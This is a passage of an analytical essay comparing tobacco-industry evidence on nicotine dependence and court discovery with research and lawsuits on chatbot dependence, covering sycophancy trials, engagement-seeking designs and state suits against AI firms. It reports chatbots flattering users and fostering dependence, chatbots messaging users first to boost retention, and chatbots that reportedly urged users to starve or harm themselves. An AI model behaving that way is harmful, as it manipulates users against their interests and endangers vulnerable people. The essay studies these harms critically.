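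In 2000 the company set up an Addiction Consensus Group of pharmacologists and psychologists, who concluded that nicotine was "not the sole determinant of smoking behavior". The group gave equal importance to how people handled stress, whom they spent time with, and whether they were starting, continuing or quitting. Company scientists were also interested in "chippers", who smoke up to five cigarettes on most days for years without becoming physically dependent. The scientists estimated that as many as a quarter of smokers might be chippers.

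A second group told senior managers in 2005 that nicotine alone could cause dependence in 2% to 50% of users. Elias and colleagues infer that something other than nicotine mainly drove compulsive use in the remaining 50% to 98%. That goes too far, since many of those people may not have used tobacco compulsively at all. Such a wide range also suggests that the group didn't really know the figure.

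The scientists' view was convenient for the company in the 1990s, when a presentation making the same argument circulated among its senior lawyers. But the scientists held it until at least 2006, long after Philip Morris had stopped denying addiction, so they probably believed it. By then the company had a commercial reason to emphasize nicotine in public. If nicotine is the whole problem, a cleaner source of nicotine would solve it, and Philip Morris hoped to sell one. Elias and colleagues could not see the documents that the company withheld as privileged, and they found few from after 2006.

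The papers undermine the argument that chatbots can't create dependence because they don't deliver a drug. If routine, stress and company account for much of why people smoke, they could also foster dependence on other products. But the papers don't show that these influences are enough on their own, because every smoker in the company's research, including the chippers, was also getting nicotine. Gambling is better evidence that dependence doesn't require a drug, since psychiatrists recognize a gambling disorder and a slot machine delivers no drug. The chippers also show that the same product can leave one person dependent and another unaffected, so an average across all users can hide a serious effect on a few.

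### Trials that change the chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot's manner can make people want more of it comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity, to vary how strongly an open model sought a relationship with the user. At the highest setting the model joked, claimed to have feelings and acted as if it cared about the friendship, while at the lowest it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings and had them chat with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

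In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet the relationship-seeking versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average, and this gap grew slightly over the month. People who used them were also more interested in having an AI companion in future, by about 6 points. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, and here the two had started to diverge.

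Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, one more person fell into this group. Among those who also discussed personal matters instead of politics, it was one more for every 11. These figures are based on which way people's ratings moved over a month, not on diagnoses. Much of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. The study also fixed how often people chatted, so it couldn't show whether they would have chosen to chat more.

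The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health. The estimated effect was zero, plus or minus 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ from one another). Discussing personal matters for a month left people slightly worse off than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations.

In another trial, people had more say over how long they chatted. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers asked for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral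 voice and 4.4 for text. Some of the gap between voice and text may come from the time it takes to say things aloud.

In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues reported that people in both voice groups ended up less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. But this comparison adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot, which the voice had affected, and such an adjustment can undo the benefit of random assignment. In the revised version, they reported no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. This offers little reassurance about heavy use, because even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes a day.

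Sycophancy has had clearer effects, though small ones. In the largest experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,364 American adults were randomly assigned to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. At the end, users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They also came closer to treating the chatbot as equal to friends and family as a source of advice. They did not spend less time with other people, and their mood was no worse.

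In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say its advice was the most useful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise found that sycophancy made people more inclined to use a chatbot again, by about half a point on the rating scale, and less inclined to repair a conflict with another person, by about the same amount. "Dependence" is a strong word for being more inclined to use a chatbot again, since people can want to return to a service after one use without depending on it.

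Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, show why a wish to return is hard to interpret. They asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to talk with one or the other for five minutes. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. They might have been forming an attachment or might have found the AI better than they expected, and either would lead them to choose it again.

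### A trial that took the chatbot away

One sign of dependence in smokers is what happens when they stop. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that blocked AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, randomly assigned to go without for either 14 days or one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for getting things done. Compared with the one-day group, the 14-day group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks later, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

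Because the trial randomly assigned who gave up AI for longer, the result can't be explained by lonely people being drawn to chatbots. But participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how they described their social lives. The trial also tested whole products, so it can't show which feature mattered, or whether any did. An assistant that answers questions well could displace conversations with colleagues even if it wasn't designed to keep people talking.

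Abstaining did not significantly affect people's emotional state, which is evidence against strong withdrawal symptoms among typical users. But everyone in the trial had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone who couldn't bear to be without a chatbot would probably have refused.

### Heavy users and self-described addicts

The most alarming findings come from comparisons that weren't randomized. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who chose to use ChatGPT for longer ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. The links were weak, with coefficients of 0.03 for loneliness and 0.10 for emotional dependence in the first version of the paper. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't rule out other causes. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may well be lonelier by the fourth, and may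 also talk to a chatbot more.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively, but acknowledged that the cause could run in either direction. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users more than once and found that those who confided more in a chatbot spent less time with people in person and had lower well-being (a coefficient of −0.11 for each). Both figures relate answers from the same later survey, so they don't show which came first. They also cover only people who kept using their chatbots, which leaves out anyone who quit because the chatbot was making them miserable.

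*The AI Genie Phenomenon* studies something closer to addiction in the clinical sense. It analysed 334 Reddit entries by people who described themselves as addicted to chatbots, and 197 of the entries mentioned symptoms. Of those 197, 55% described a chatbot dominating the person's thoughts or behaviour, 32% described conflict with other parts of life, 23% described relapse and 19% described withdrawal. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and felt chest pain when doing anything else. Role-play in invented worlds was the most common type of addiction, ahead of attachment to a companion, and a few people were addicted to asking questions.

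These accounts show that some people have symptoms that a clinician would take seriously. They can't show how many, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. They also can't show that a chatbot's design was responsible, since some of the role-players had struggled with compulsive daydreaming before they used one.

### Objections to the comparison with nicotine

A chatbot contains no substance, but researchers can still test whether people respond to different doses of a design feature. Those who studied ammonia in cigarettes could measure nicotine in smokers' blood, and flattery has no equivalent test. Kirk and colleagues instead precisely controlled how strongly a model sought a relationship with its users, and people's responses varied with the setting. Attachment peaked at a moderate setting and fell at the highest one, much as cigarette makers found that too much nicotine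 made smoke unpleasant. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was a little below the peak.

Warmth has no unit that works across products. A milligram of nicotine is the same in any brand, but a steering strength of 0.5 applies only to the model and vector in the experiment. A regulator therefore couldn't limit warmth the way it could cap nicotine in every cigarette. It can still ask whether a particular feature changes what people do, compared with the same product without it.

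Many users say chatbots help them, but that doesn't rule out dependence, since smokers also get real relief from a cigarette. *Frictionless Love* extracted 11,245 reported benefits and 10,852 reported harms from its Reddit posts, and one person quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon* said a chatbot helped them seek medical care. These reports still deserve weight, because a rule that made companions colder for everyone could take something valuable from people who have few alternatives.

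The word "addiction" may also turn ordinary enthusiasm into an illness. *Frictionless Love* discusses a post about someone who sent an AI boyfriend a picture of a burrito and was then blushing and distracted at work. The researchers counted this as two signs of behavioural addiction, a standard by which most people who have had a crush would qualify as addicted. They also replaced tolerance, one of the six signs in the framework they used, with attachment to the chatbot, which is a different thing. Critics of the idea of chatbot addiction say there is too little evidence that it has impaired people's lives, and they are right that the evidence doesn't yet support the label. An auditor can avoid much of this argument by asking whether a feature leads people to spend time in ways they themselves regret.

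### An experiment that could settle a case

Suppose a companion app replies to "goodnight" with a hint that it has one more thing to say. The farewell experiment described earlier showed that such hints keep people talking for a few more minutes, but it did not show how they felt about those minutes later. To find out, the company could randomly assign new users to the app with or without the hint for eight weeks. A month after that, independent surveyors would show each person a log of their own use and ask how much of that time they would choose to spend again.

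The time that people would choose again is their endorsed use. An auditor can then work out how much of the extra use people endorse:

endorsed share of extra use = (E₁ − E₀) / (U₁ − U₀)

U is the average number of minutes per week, and E is the average number of endorsed minutes. The subscript is 1 with the feature and 0 without it. The table gives three possible results, using invented numbers.

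| Version (invented numbers) | Minutes a week | Share endorsed | Endorsed minutes | Regretted minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 100 | 70% | 70 | 30 |
| With the hint, result A | 120 | 75% | 90 | 30 |
| With the hint, result B | 120 | 65% | 78 | 42 |
| With the hint, result C | 120 | 55% | 66 | 54 |

An ordinary A/B test that measured only use would show the same 20% increase in all three cases. In result A, people endorse all 20 extra minutes, so the company has probably improved its app. In result B, they endorse 8 of the 20, or 40%. They judge their time less favorably overall, which is evidence against the feature, though some users may still benefit from it. Result C is much worse, because people spend 20 more minutes on the app each week but find 4 fewer minutes worthwhile, so the feature has raised use against their interest, as they see it.

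The experiment needs a lot of people. If endorsed minutes typically varied by 100 from one person to another (also an invented figure), a test with 10,000 people in each group would measure the 4-minute loss to within about 3 minutes. With 1,000 in each group, the margin would be about 9 minutes, and the loss could easily be due to chance. A company with millions of users can quickly find 20,000 people for the test, but a university would struggle to recruit that many.

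The survey has to include people who stopped using the app. Otherwise, if those who hated the hint had left, result C could look like result A. The auditor should also choose a few subgroups in advance to examine separately, such as people who were lonely at the start. If the hint harmed only 2% of users, each group of 10,000 would contain about 200 of them, and their regrets would barely move the average.

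People can regret using an app without depending on it, just as they can regret watching a bad film. To test for dependence, the researchers could ask a random half of each group to give up the app for a week, then record cravings, distress and failed attempts to stay away. If these were more common among people who had received the hint, that would suggest the hint had created dependence. The other half of each group could give up a different daily habit, to check that people weren't just missing a routine. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used a similar comparison, asking some people to chat with Replika for 21 days and others to play word games such as Wordle.

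If an app already has a feature, the company can test whether it harms users by removing it for half of them. Nobody faces a new risk, so this avoids the ethical concern about exposing people to a possibly harmful feature in order to study it.

A bad survey result would be stronger evidence than a good one. If users say that a feature took time they would rather have back, the company can't easily reply that it was only giving them what they wanted. But users may sincerely endorse time with a chatbot that flatters them while their friendships get worse, as the popularity of the sycophantic version in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests. The survey should therefore also ask about sleep, work and time with other people.

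## Leaks, investigations and court discovery

A company may already have run an experiment like this one, or considered it and rejected it. Outsiders usually find out only if an employee leaks internal documents, or if a government agency or a court makes the company hand them over. With cigarettes, all three happened between 1994 and 1998, after four decades of lawsuits that had revealed very little.

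The first such lawsuit dates from 1954. *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents* (Walburn, 1999) reports that the tobacco companies turned over virtually no internal papers in the 1950s, 1960s or 1970s. They had good reason to withhold them. In 1970 David Hardy, an industry lawyer, warned Brown & Williamson's general counsel that if a plaintiff could show that a company knew smoking was dangerous, the plaintiff might win punitive damages and the effect on judge and jury would "undoubtedly be devastating". *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) quotes this letter and a 1988 memo in which a Reynolds lawyer explained that the company won its cases by making the other side spend all its money.

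In 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded $400,000 to Antonio Cipollone, whose wife Rose had smoked all her life and died of lung cancer. Wietlispach (2025) recounts in *Up in Smoke* that the award was overturned on appeal. The family's law firm asked to leave tobacco litigation in 1993, after ten years, citing the cost. But the case had forced tobacco companies to hand over thousands of pages of confidential papers, the first that any plaintiff had obtained in large numbers.

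### Brown & Williamson's papers and the Y-1 plant

In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, made public about 4,000 pages of documents from the company and its British affiliates. The documents described how the industry's lawyers had encouraged research that prolonged the "controversy" over smoking and disease, and had suppressed research that might end it. The Journal of the American Medical Association devoted an issue to them. Brown & Williamson later had to produce more than four million pages, although many lawyers had thought the leaked documents were all that plaintiffs needed.

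The FDA was meanwhile investigating nicotine under its commissioner, David Kessler (no relation to the judge in the 2006 case). American law counts a product as a drug if its maker intended it "to affect the structure or any function of the body". In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Written Direct Examination of Dr. David A. Kessler* (2004), he explained that the agency therefore had to show both what nicotine does and what the companies intended it to do, and an auditor of a chatbot faces the same difficulty.

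On 3 May 1994 an FDA official, Ann Witt, asked Brown & Williamson executives whether they had bred a high-nicotine tobacco plant. They said that "it wasn't feasible", the Roanoke Times reported the following month. The company had applied for a patent on such a plant, Y-1, and had withdrawn the application in March. Y-1 had twice the normal nicotine of flue-cured tobacco. When Brown & Williamson heard how much the investigators knew, it asked for another meeting. It then told them that it had 4 million pounds of Y-1 leaf in storage and had used it in five brands, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Accuses Company of High-Nicotine Plot* (1998).

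The admission settled whether Brown & Williamson controlled nicotine levels, but not why. The company said it had hoped to lower the tar in cigarettes without also lowering the nicotine, which would be a respectable purpose, but papers that came out later make this harder to accept as the full explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Secret Papers Detail Big Tobacco's Search for Stronger Nicotine*, an Associated Press investigation, quotes a 1979 company report proposing a very-low-tar cigarette with "considerably more impact" than its official nicotine figure would suggest. Whoever wrote the report thus expected the government's test to miss the effect. Sharon Boyse, a Brown & Williamson scientist, replied that many of the reports were pure science with no commercial application. That may be true of some of them, but the company did sell cigarettes containing Y-1. The Minnesota Daily's *Attorney: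 Company manipulated nicotine* describes a letter, later introduced in court by Minnesota, that mentions a programme to obtain, "by genetic means, any level of nicotine desired".

Jeffrey Wigand, a former vice president of Brown & Williamson, testified in November 1995 that the head of leaf blending had several times hidden Y-1 seeds in cigarette packs and carried them to Brazil. The company attacked him publicly and sued him for breaking a confidentiality agreement. It dropped the suit only as part of a proposed national settlement in 1997.

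The criminal case that followed supported Wigand's account of the seeds. In January 1998 the Justice Department charged DNA Plant Technology, the biotechnology company that had improved Y-1 for Brown & Williamson, with conspiring to export tobacco seed without a permit. The company pleaded guilty, according to the Minnesota Daily, although it had complained in 1994 that the FDA commissioner distorted its role, as BioCentury's *DNAP Contests Kessler's Accusations* (1994) reported. The offence was a misdemeanour under a rule that Congress had repealed in 1991, and prosecutors did not have to prove why anyone wanted more nicotine.

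The FDA claimed authority over cigarettes in 1996, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had not given it that authority. By then the evidence was public, and states had used it in their own lawsuits.

### Minnesota's demand for documents

Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the tobacco industry in August 1994. The companies offered to hand over the documents they had already produced in other cases, but Minnesota refused the offer and obtained about 35 million pages in all. Philip Morris, which had previously produced about 140,000 pages, produced more than six million. Brown & Williamson had previously produced 1,350 pages, and its British affiliates, which had never produced any, turned over several million.

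The companies objected to almost every request. Their lawyers said they did not know what Minnesota meant by "addictive", "smoking and health" or "document destruction policies". When the boxes arrived, some held thousands of pages about tobacco beetles. Walburn's team read everything page by page and copied only one or two percent of the papers in the Minneapolis depository.

Minnesota's fight for the companies' document indexes mattered more than most fights over particular papers. Since the 1980s the companies' lawyers had catalogued millions of documents on smoking and health, which cost Reynolds alone $90 million. The companies first denied having such indexes, then said they were protected as lawyers' work. Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered them to hand over the facts in each entry, such as author, date, recipient and title, but let them black out the lawyers' comments. He calculated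 that without an index, five lawyers working twelve-hour days and reading a page a minute would need nine years to read nine million pages. Minnesota got the indexes after sixteen months, eight orders and an appeal to the US Supreme Court.

A plaintiff suing a chatbot developer would want an equivalent index of the company's experiments. Software can now process 35 million pages quickly, so overwhelming an opponent with documents is less effective than it was. But a plaintiff can't easily request the records of an experiment without knowing that it took place.

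Discovery can produce only documents that still exist. Minnesota found a handwritten note by Thomas Osdene, a senior research official at Philip Morris, about sending documents to a company laboratory in Cologne, Germany. He added that any important papers that had to come to him should go to his home, where he would "act on them and destroy". Osdene invoked his right not to incriminate himself when he was asked about this and other papers under oath.

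### Research that went through lawyers

Legal privilege covers legal advice, and a related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. Sending a scientific finding to a lawyer does not alone bring it under either protection, but an opponent who can't see a document has trouble proving that it contains only science.

The cigarette companies jointly funded the Council for Tobacco Research, which they presented to the public as independent. Lawyers chose the council's "special projects". According to a document from the cigarette maker Liggett, a proposal that the council's scientific director didn't like became a "lawyers' special project" instead. The industry did not intend to publish these projects and claimed legal privilege over the results. In 1978, a senior official at the council suggested that it should call itself the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

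Reynolds claimed privilege over more than 2,500 research reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, arguing that he had written them as a consultant to its legal department. When Minnesota's lawyers questioned Colby under oath, they asked whether he had really done his analysis for the whole company. "It was channeled through the lawyers," he answered. Another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, wrote a report in 1955 called "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies". In its list of withheld documents, the company described it only as a report on "a smoking and health issue", prepared at the legal department's request.

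To get past privilege, Minnesota relied mainly on the crime-fraud exception, under which privilege does not protect communications that a client used to further a crime or fraud. Minnesota alleged that the companies had committed fraud by promising the public honest research into the dangers of smoking while using lawyers to hide what they found. In May 1997 Judge Fitzpatrick ruled that the state had made a prima facie case, meaning that its evidence was sufficient unless the companies could rebut it. He also held that a manufacturer has a duty to study the safety of its product and warn customers of what it learns, so a company could not treat such research purely as preparation for lawsuits.

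Minnesota had to show signs of fraud in the companies' withheld papers before it was allowed to read them. It did this using papers they hadn't withheld, including memos in which scientists complained about the lawyers. Liggett also helped by settling early and giving up privilege over about 2,000 documents. After the court ordered the release of 834 of these, a congressman who had subpoenaed them posted most of them online.

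The other companies still claimed privilege over more than 230,000 documents. The judge had calculated that reviewing even a smaller number, at five minutes each, would take one lawyer more than six years of work. He therefore had the documents sorted by subject, and a special master, a lawyer appointed to help the court, read a random sample from each group. Once the companies learned which documents were in the sample, they quickly withdrew many of their privilege claims to them. The special master kept those documents in the sample; removing them would have made the rest look more deserving of privilege.

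He gave the companies another chance to rebut the charge of fraud. They said that Minnesota had picked out the worst papers, but did not dispute their contents or produce others to show that the selection was unfair. In February 1998, with the trial under way, he recommended releasing about 39,000 documents, roughly a sixth of those the companies had withheld. Some had never been privileged, and others came under the exception. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, which refused on 6 April to delay the release. The case settled on 8 May, just before it was due to go to the jury.

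Ciresi and colleagues were Minnesota's lawyers, and their title makes their view clear, but the court's orders support their main points. The released papers could look worse than they were. In one memo, a Reynolds scientist discussed "invalidating" about 15 research reports a year, but the Minnesota Daily reported that nothing in evidence that day suggested the company had removed any from its files.

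Rodgman's report reached Minnesota 43 years after he wrote it. In 1958 three visiting British scientists reported that nearly everyone they met in the American industry believed smoking caused lung cancer, and their report stayed hidden for almost 40 years. The 1963 memo calling nicotine addictive remained secret throughout the lawsuits of the 1980s. The Tobacco Institute's 1980 memo on addiction and "free choice" first came out in the Minnesota case, which began 14 years later. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), who used the released papers to study the industry's influence on a scientific report, note that the companies were still withholding some important papers as privileged or confidential.

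### Social media companies in court

For years, plaintiffs rarely reached discovery against an internet company. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post, and judges often dismissed cases on that ground before anyone had to produce a document. Wietlispach traces how this changed. In one case, three boys died in a car crash minutes after one of them opened a Snapchat filter that displayed their speed. A federal appeals court let the parents sue because their complaint was about a feature Snap had designed, not about anything a user had posted. Once courts accept this distinction, plaintiffs can ask how and why the company designed the feature.

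Thousands of families, school districts and states have since sued over designs that they say addict children. At a hearing in Los Angeles in October 2025, their lawyers showed internal documents over the companies' repeated objections. TikTok's documents described a "slot machine effect", and Snap's linked compulsive use to "streaks", which count the consecutive days that two people exchange messages. Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* (2025) also reports that Judge Carolyn Kuhl had barred the plaintiffs' scientific experts from discussing what the companies intended, so jurors would have to judge that from the documents and the people who wrote them.

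Meta's lawyer argued that the first plaintiff's complaint was really about content. She said Facebook also has notifications and endless scroll, yet the plaintiff wasn't addicted to it. Snap said its records showed another plaintiff using his account for less than four minutes in total, though his lawyers thought he had other accounts. These objections are serious because a memo about what a feature does to users in general can't establish what it did to one teenager.

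More documents came out of a separate federal case in February 2026, during the Los Angeles trial. They show that Facebook employees had proposed a public audit of its potentially addictive features in the autumn of 2018. Duffy reports in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were 'addictive,' documents show* that the employees suspected features such as video autoplay and endless scroll of promoting "frequent, automatic, undesired behaviors". They wanted to identify the features responsible and change them. According to a planning document, the audit might help the company "preempt any regulations", but its possible drawbacks included a loss of engagement.

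Facebook never carried out the audit. Meta told Duffy that it had done other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and to default settings that pause teenagers' notifications overnight. It had also published a survey of 20,000 users in 2019, in which about 3% of American users reported problematic use. This is evidence that Facebook had not simply suppressed the question. But the survey only estimated how many people had a problem. Designers would have needed the audit to decide what to remove, because it would have looked for the features that caused the problem.

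In another chat from the unsealed papers, Meta researchers called Instagram a drug and themselves "basically pushers". This is weaker evidence than the audit proposal, which names features, describes how they might work and records what the company might lose by changing them. People exaggerate in chats, and the companies say that such excerpts are misleading.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, and a New Mexico jury found against Meta. Stan puts the social media verdicts at $375 million. Meta's executives had told the Los Angeles jurors that people could use its apps too much without being clinically addicted, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified that the company aimed to maximize "value" to users. The verdicts show that this kind of case can persuade ordinary people, but not which documents persuaded them. The awards could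 also be overturned on appeal, as the Cipollone family's was.

Tennessee's lawsuit against Meta went to trial on 27 July, and in August the Nashville jury saw the most direct comparison with tobacco. Thomas Wynter, a senior Meta researcher who studied users' experience, had written in an internal chat, "I feel like I'm in a tobacco company strategy meeting". In a video deposition, he struggled to explain the message, then said he had probably been trying to guilt his manager into giving him engineers to work on harmful content. MLex (2026) reports that he also believed in Meta's efforts to reduce such content and said the company had made surprising progress in 2024.

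Wynter's other messages are more useful. In 2023 he wrote that the algorithm was "absolutely tuned to maximize engagement", for teenagers as much as for adults, and that he wasn't sure Meta's lawyers on youth issues realized this. This message bears on control and aim, and it contradicts Zuckerberg's description of the company's goal more directly than any remark about tobacco does. Wynter also called the states' allegations "somewhat hard to refute". After Meta objected, the judge told jurors not to treat that as a legal opinion, because Wynter isn't a lawyer. In 2022 he had mentioned studies in which people's well-being improved when they stopped using Facebook, so at least one researcher at Meta knew of evidence of harm.

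Tennessee called a child psychologist, Parker Huston, to connect the features with patients. He said that social media use caused the conditions of 15% to 20% of his teenage patients, and that features such as infinite scroll and push notifications contributed significantly to their problems. He based this on his clinical judgement of people who came to him for help, not on an experiment. The state had paid him about $40,000.

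### The chatbot cases

Section 230 protects chatbot companies less than social media companies, because a chatbot company's own model writes the replies. Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots, so cases against AI companies should reach discovery more often than early social media cases did. So far, though, these cases have mostly revealed what chatbots said to people, not how companies designed them.

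In 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, alleging that conversations with one of its chatbots contributed to his death. Her suit also named Google, which had rehired the company's two founders. Other families also sued, and the parties settled the suits in January 2026, before any jury could examine the company's design records.

That same month, Kentucky sued the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. It was the first state to take an AI chatbot to court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), an article by lawyers whose firm advises companies facing such cases. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Character.AI's characters put engagement ahead of children's well-being, and that the founders knew the danger because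 they had worked on LaMDA, a chatbot that Google declined to release over safety concerns. It also quotes a 2023 interview in which Shazeer said they wanted to build their product and "launch as fast as we can".

All of that was already public, and it suggests haste more than a plan to make anyone dependent. The state blacked out other passages when it filed, and these became public in October. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, describes them as conversations from 2025 in which chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves. The passages also included a March 2025 email in which a user complained to the company about abuse by a chatbot.

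If the email is genuine, the company had notice of that kind of harm from that date. The conversations are evidence of what the product did. Neither the email nor the conversations show that Character.AI rewarded its chatbots for keeping people talking, and telling a user to go away and die seems unlikely to keep them talking. The company has since stopped open-ended chats for users under 18 and added tools to help people in a crisis. Oberoi couldn't reproduce the replies, but one reporter's attempt is weak evidence about a product with millions of users.

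Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints have long passages in common. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports their main charge, that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states cite ChatGPT's agreeableness and its imitation of human feeling as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent. In response, OpenAI has pointed to its protections for users of different ages.

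People who say that ChatGPT harmed them or their families have brought more than a dozen further cases in California. Many of these are now proceeding together before one court, so each plaintiff doesn't have to fight separately for the same records. Similarly, every other state suing the tobacco industry obtained a set of Minnesota's copied documents. Nine state courts and the California proceeding are all considering OpenAI's conduct, so a ruling that opened its experiment logs in one of them could help plaintiffs in the rest.

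| Defendant | What internal records have shown | What plaintiffs allege beyond that | The company's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Staff proposed auditing features for compulsive use in 2018; a researcher wrote that the algorithm maximized engagement | That it knowingly designed features to addict children | It aims at value to users, studied problematic use and added safeguards |
| Character.AI | Harmful conversations and a user's complaint from 2025, as quoted in Kentucky's filing | That it put engagement ahead of children's well-being and that its founders knew the risk | It has restricted chats for minors and added crisis tools |
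| OpenAI | Staff tracked return visits and had a target for daily use, according to press reports | That it used sycophancy to build dependency and misled the public about safety | Return visits show usefulness, and it has protections for different ages |

In the table, only the records on Meta both came largely from discovery and show the company's thinking about particular features. The records on Character.AI include nothing comparable to Chai's account of how it trained its reward model. The records on OpenAI lack the messages and test results behind the company's own account of the GPT-4o update.

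### Leaks from AI companies

Most of what the public knows about engagement targets at AI companies comes from employees who talked to journalists or passed them memos. The memo setting OpenAI's 5% goal for daily users is one example. Another is a set of guidelines from a contractor helping to train Meta's chatbots, which Business Insider published in July 2025. The guidelines described chatbots that would message users first to improve retention. Meta said that a chatbot would write only to people who had recently talked to it, and would stop if they ignored the first message. Such a plain statement of the aim is rare, but the guidelines contain no information about whether users were better or worse off.

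Leaks arrive sooner than documents from court discovery, but the leaker chooses what to include. A journalist often has only a memo, without the replies and attached test results that a court can order the company to produce.

Whether American law protects the employee depends on what they report and to whom. Securities law protects employees who tell the SEC, the financial regulator, that a company has broken securities rules, for instance by misleading investors. California protects employees who tell a government agency or a superior about something they reasonably believe to be illegal. If a company there publicly denied optimizing for engagement, an engineer who had seen the reward used to optimize for it could probably report this to the state's attorney general as consumer deception, but telling a newspaper would be much riskier.

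California's law on the most advanced AI models, SB 53, adds protection for some safety staff, but mainly when they report catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A companion app that leaves a million people somewhat lonelier doesn't meet that definition. If the company has made no false statement about the app, it hasn't clearly broken any law either, so even the broader protection may not apply. Wigand's experience suggests why this matters, since a company can make an insider's life miserable by suing, even if it never wins the case.

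### How lawsuits can fail to produce the evidence

Discovery usually comes after the harm, although the delay has shortened. Rodgman's report became public after 43 years, Facebook's proposed audit after about seven, and Wynter's messages from 2023 after less than three. But ChatGPT users had the sycophantic version of GPT-4o for only a few days. A court that obtained records about that version three years later would be too late to prevent anyone from using it, though it could still compensate the people harmed.

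Settlements can end discovery early, as they did for the families who sued Character.AI. A grieving family has good reason to accept an offer instead of waiting years for a trial, and has no duty to keep litigating for the public's benefit. States can hold out longer, as Minnesota did when it obtained the tobacco companies' privileged documents a month before settling.

Secrecy orders are another obstacle. In the early tobacco cases, companies demanded confidentiality for the documents they produced, so one plaintiff's lawyers couldn't share them with the next, who had to start over. Kentucky's passages about Character.AI stayed hidden for nine months. Some secrecy is justified, because chat logs contain details of people's illnesses, affairs and personal crises, and users who never joined the lawsuit shouldn't find theirs in a court file. The weights in a reward formula reveal only the company's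 secrets, so a judge can treat them differently from chat logs.

Most damagingly, the threat of lawsuits may discourage research. In 1967 Reynolds opened a laboratory, the "mouse house", to study the effects of smoke on animals. Early results showed marked emphysema, a lung disease, in mice. Reynolds closed the laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. It cited commercial reasons, but a British American Tobacco memo from the time describes both a tacit agreement among American companies not to do such research in-house and a complaint from Philip Morris's president shortly before the closure. The special master found that the companies had not rebutted the evidence of a "gentleman's agreement".

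The law can also give companies a reason to study their products' harms. In 1964 Philip Morris's head of research, Helmut Wakeham, argued that failing to study the health effects of smoking "could give rise to negligence charges". Judge Fitzpatrick took a similar view in a ruling on a manufacturer's duty. Lawsuits may also lead companies to improve a product before any documents become public. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats while families were suing it, and OpenAI added rules for how its models should treat teenagers soon after state attorneys general began writing to AI companies. Legal pressure probably contributed to these changes, though the timing doesn't prove that it was the reason.

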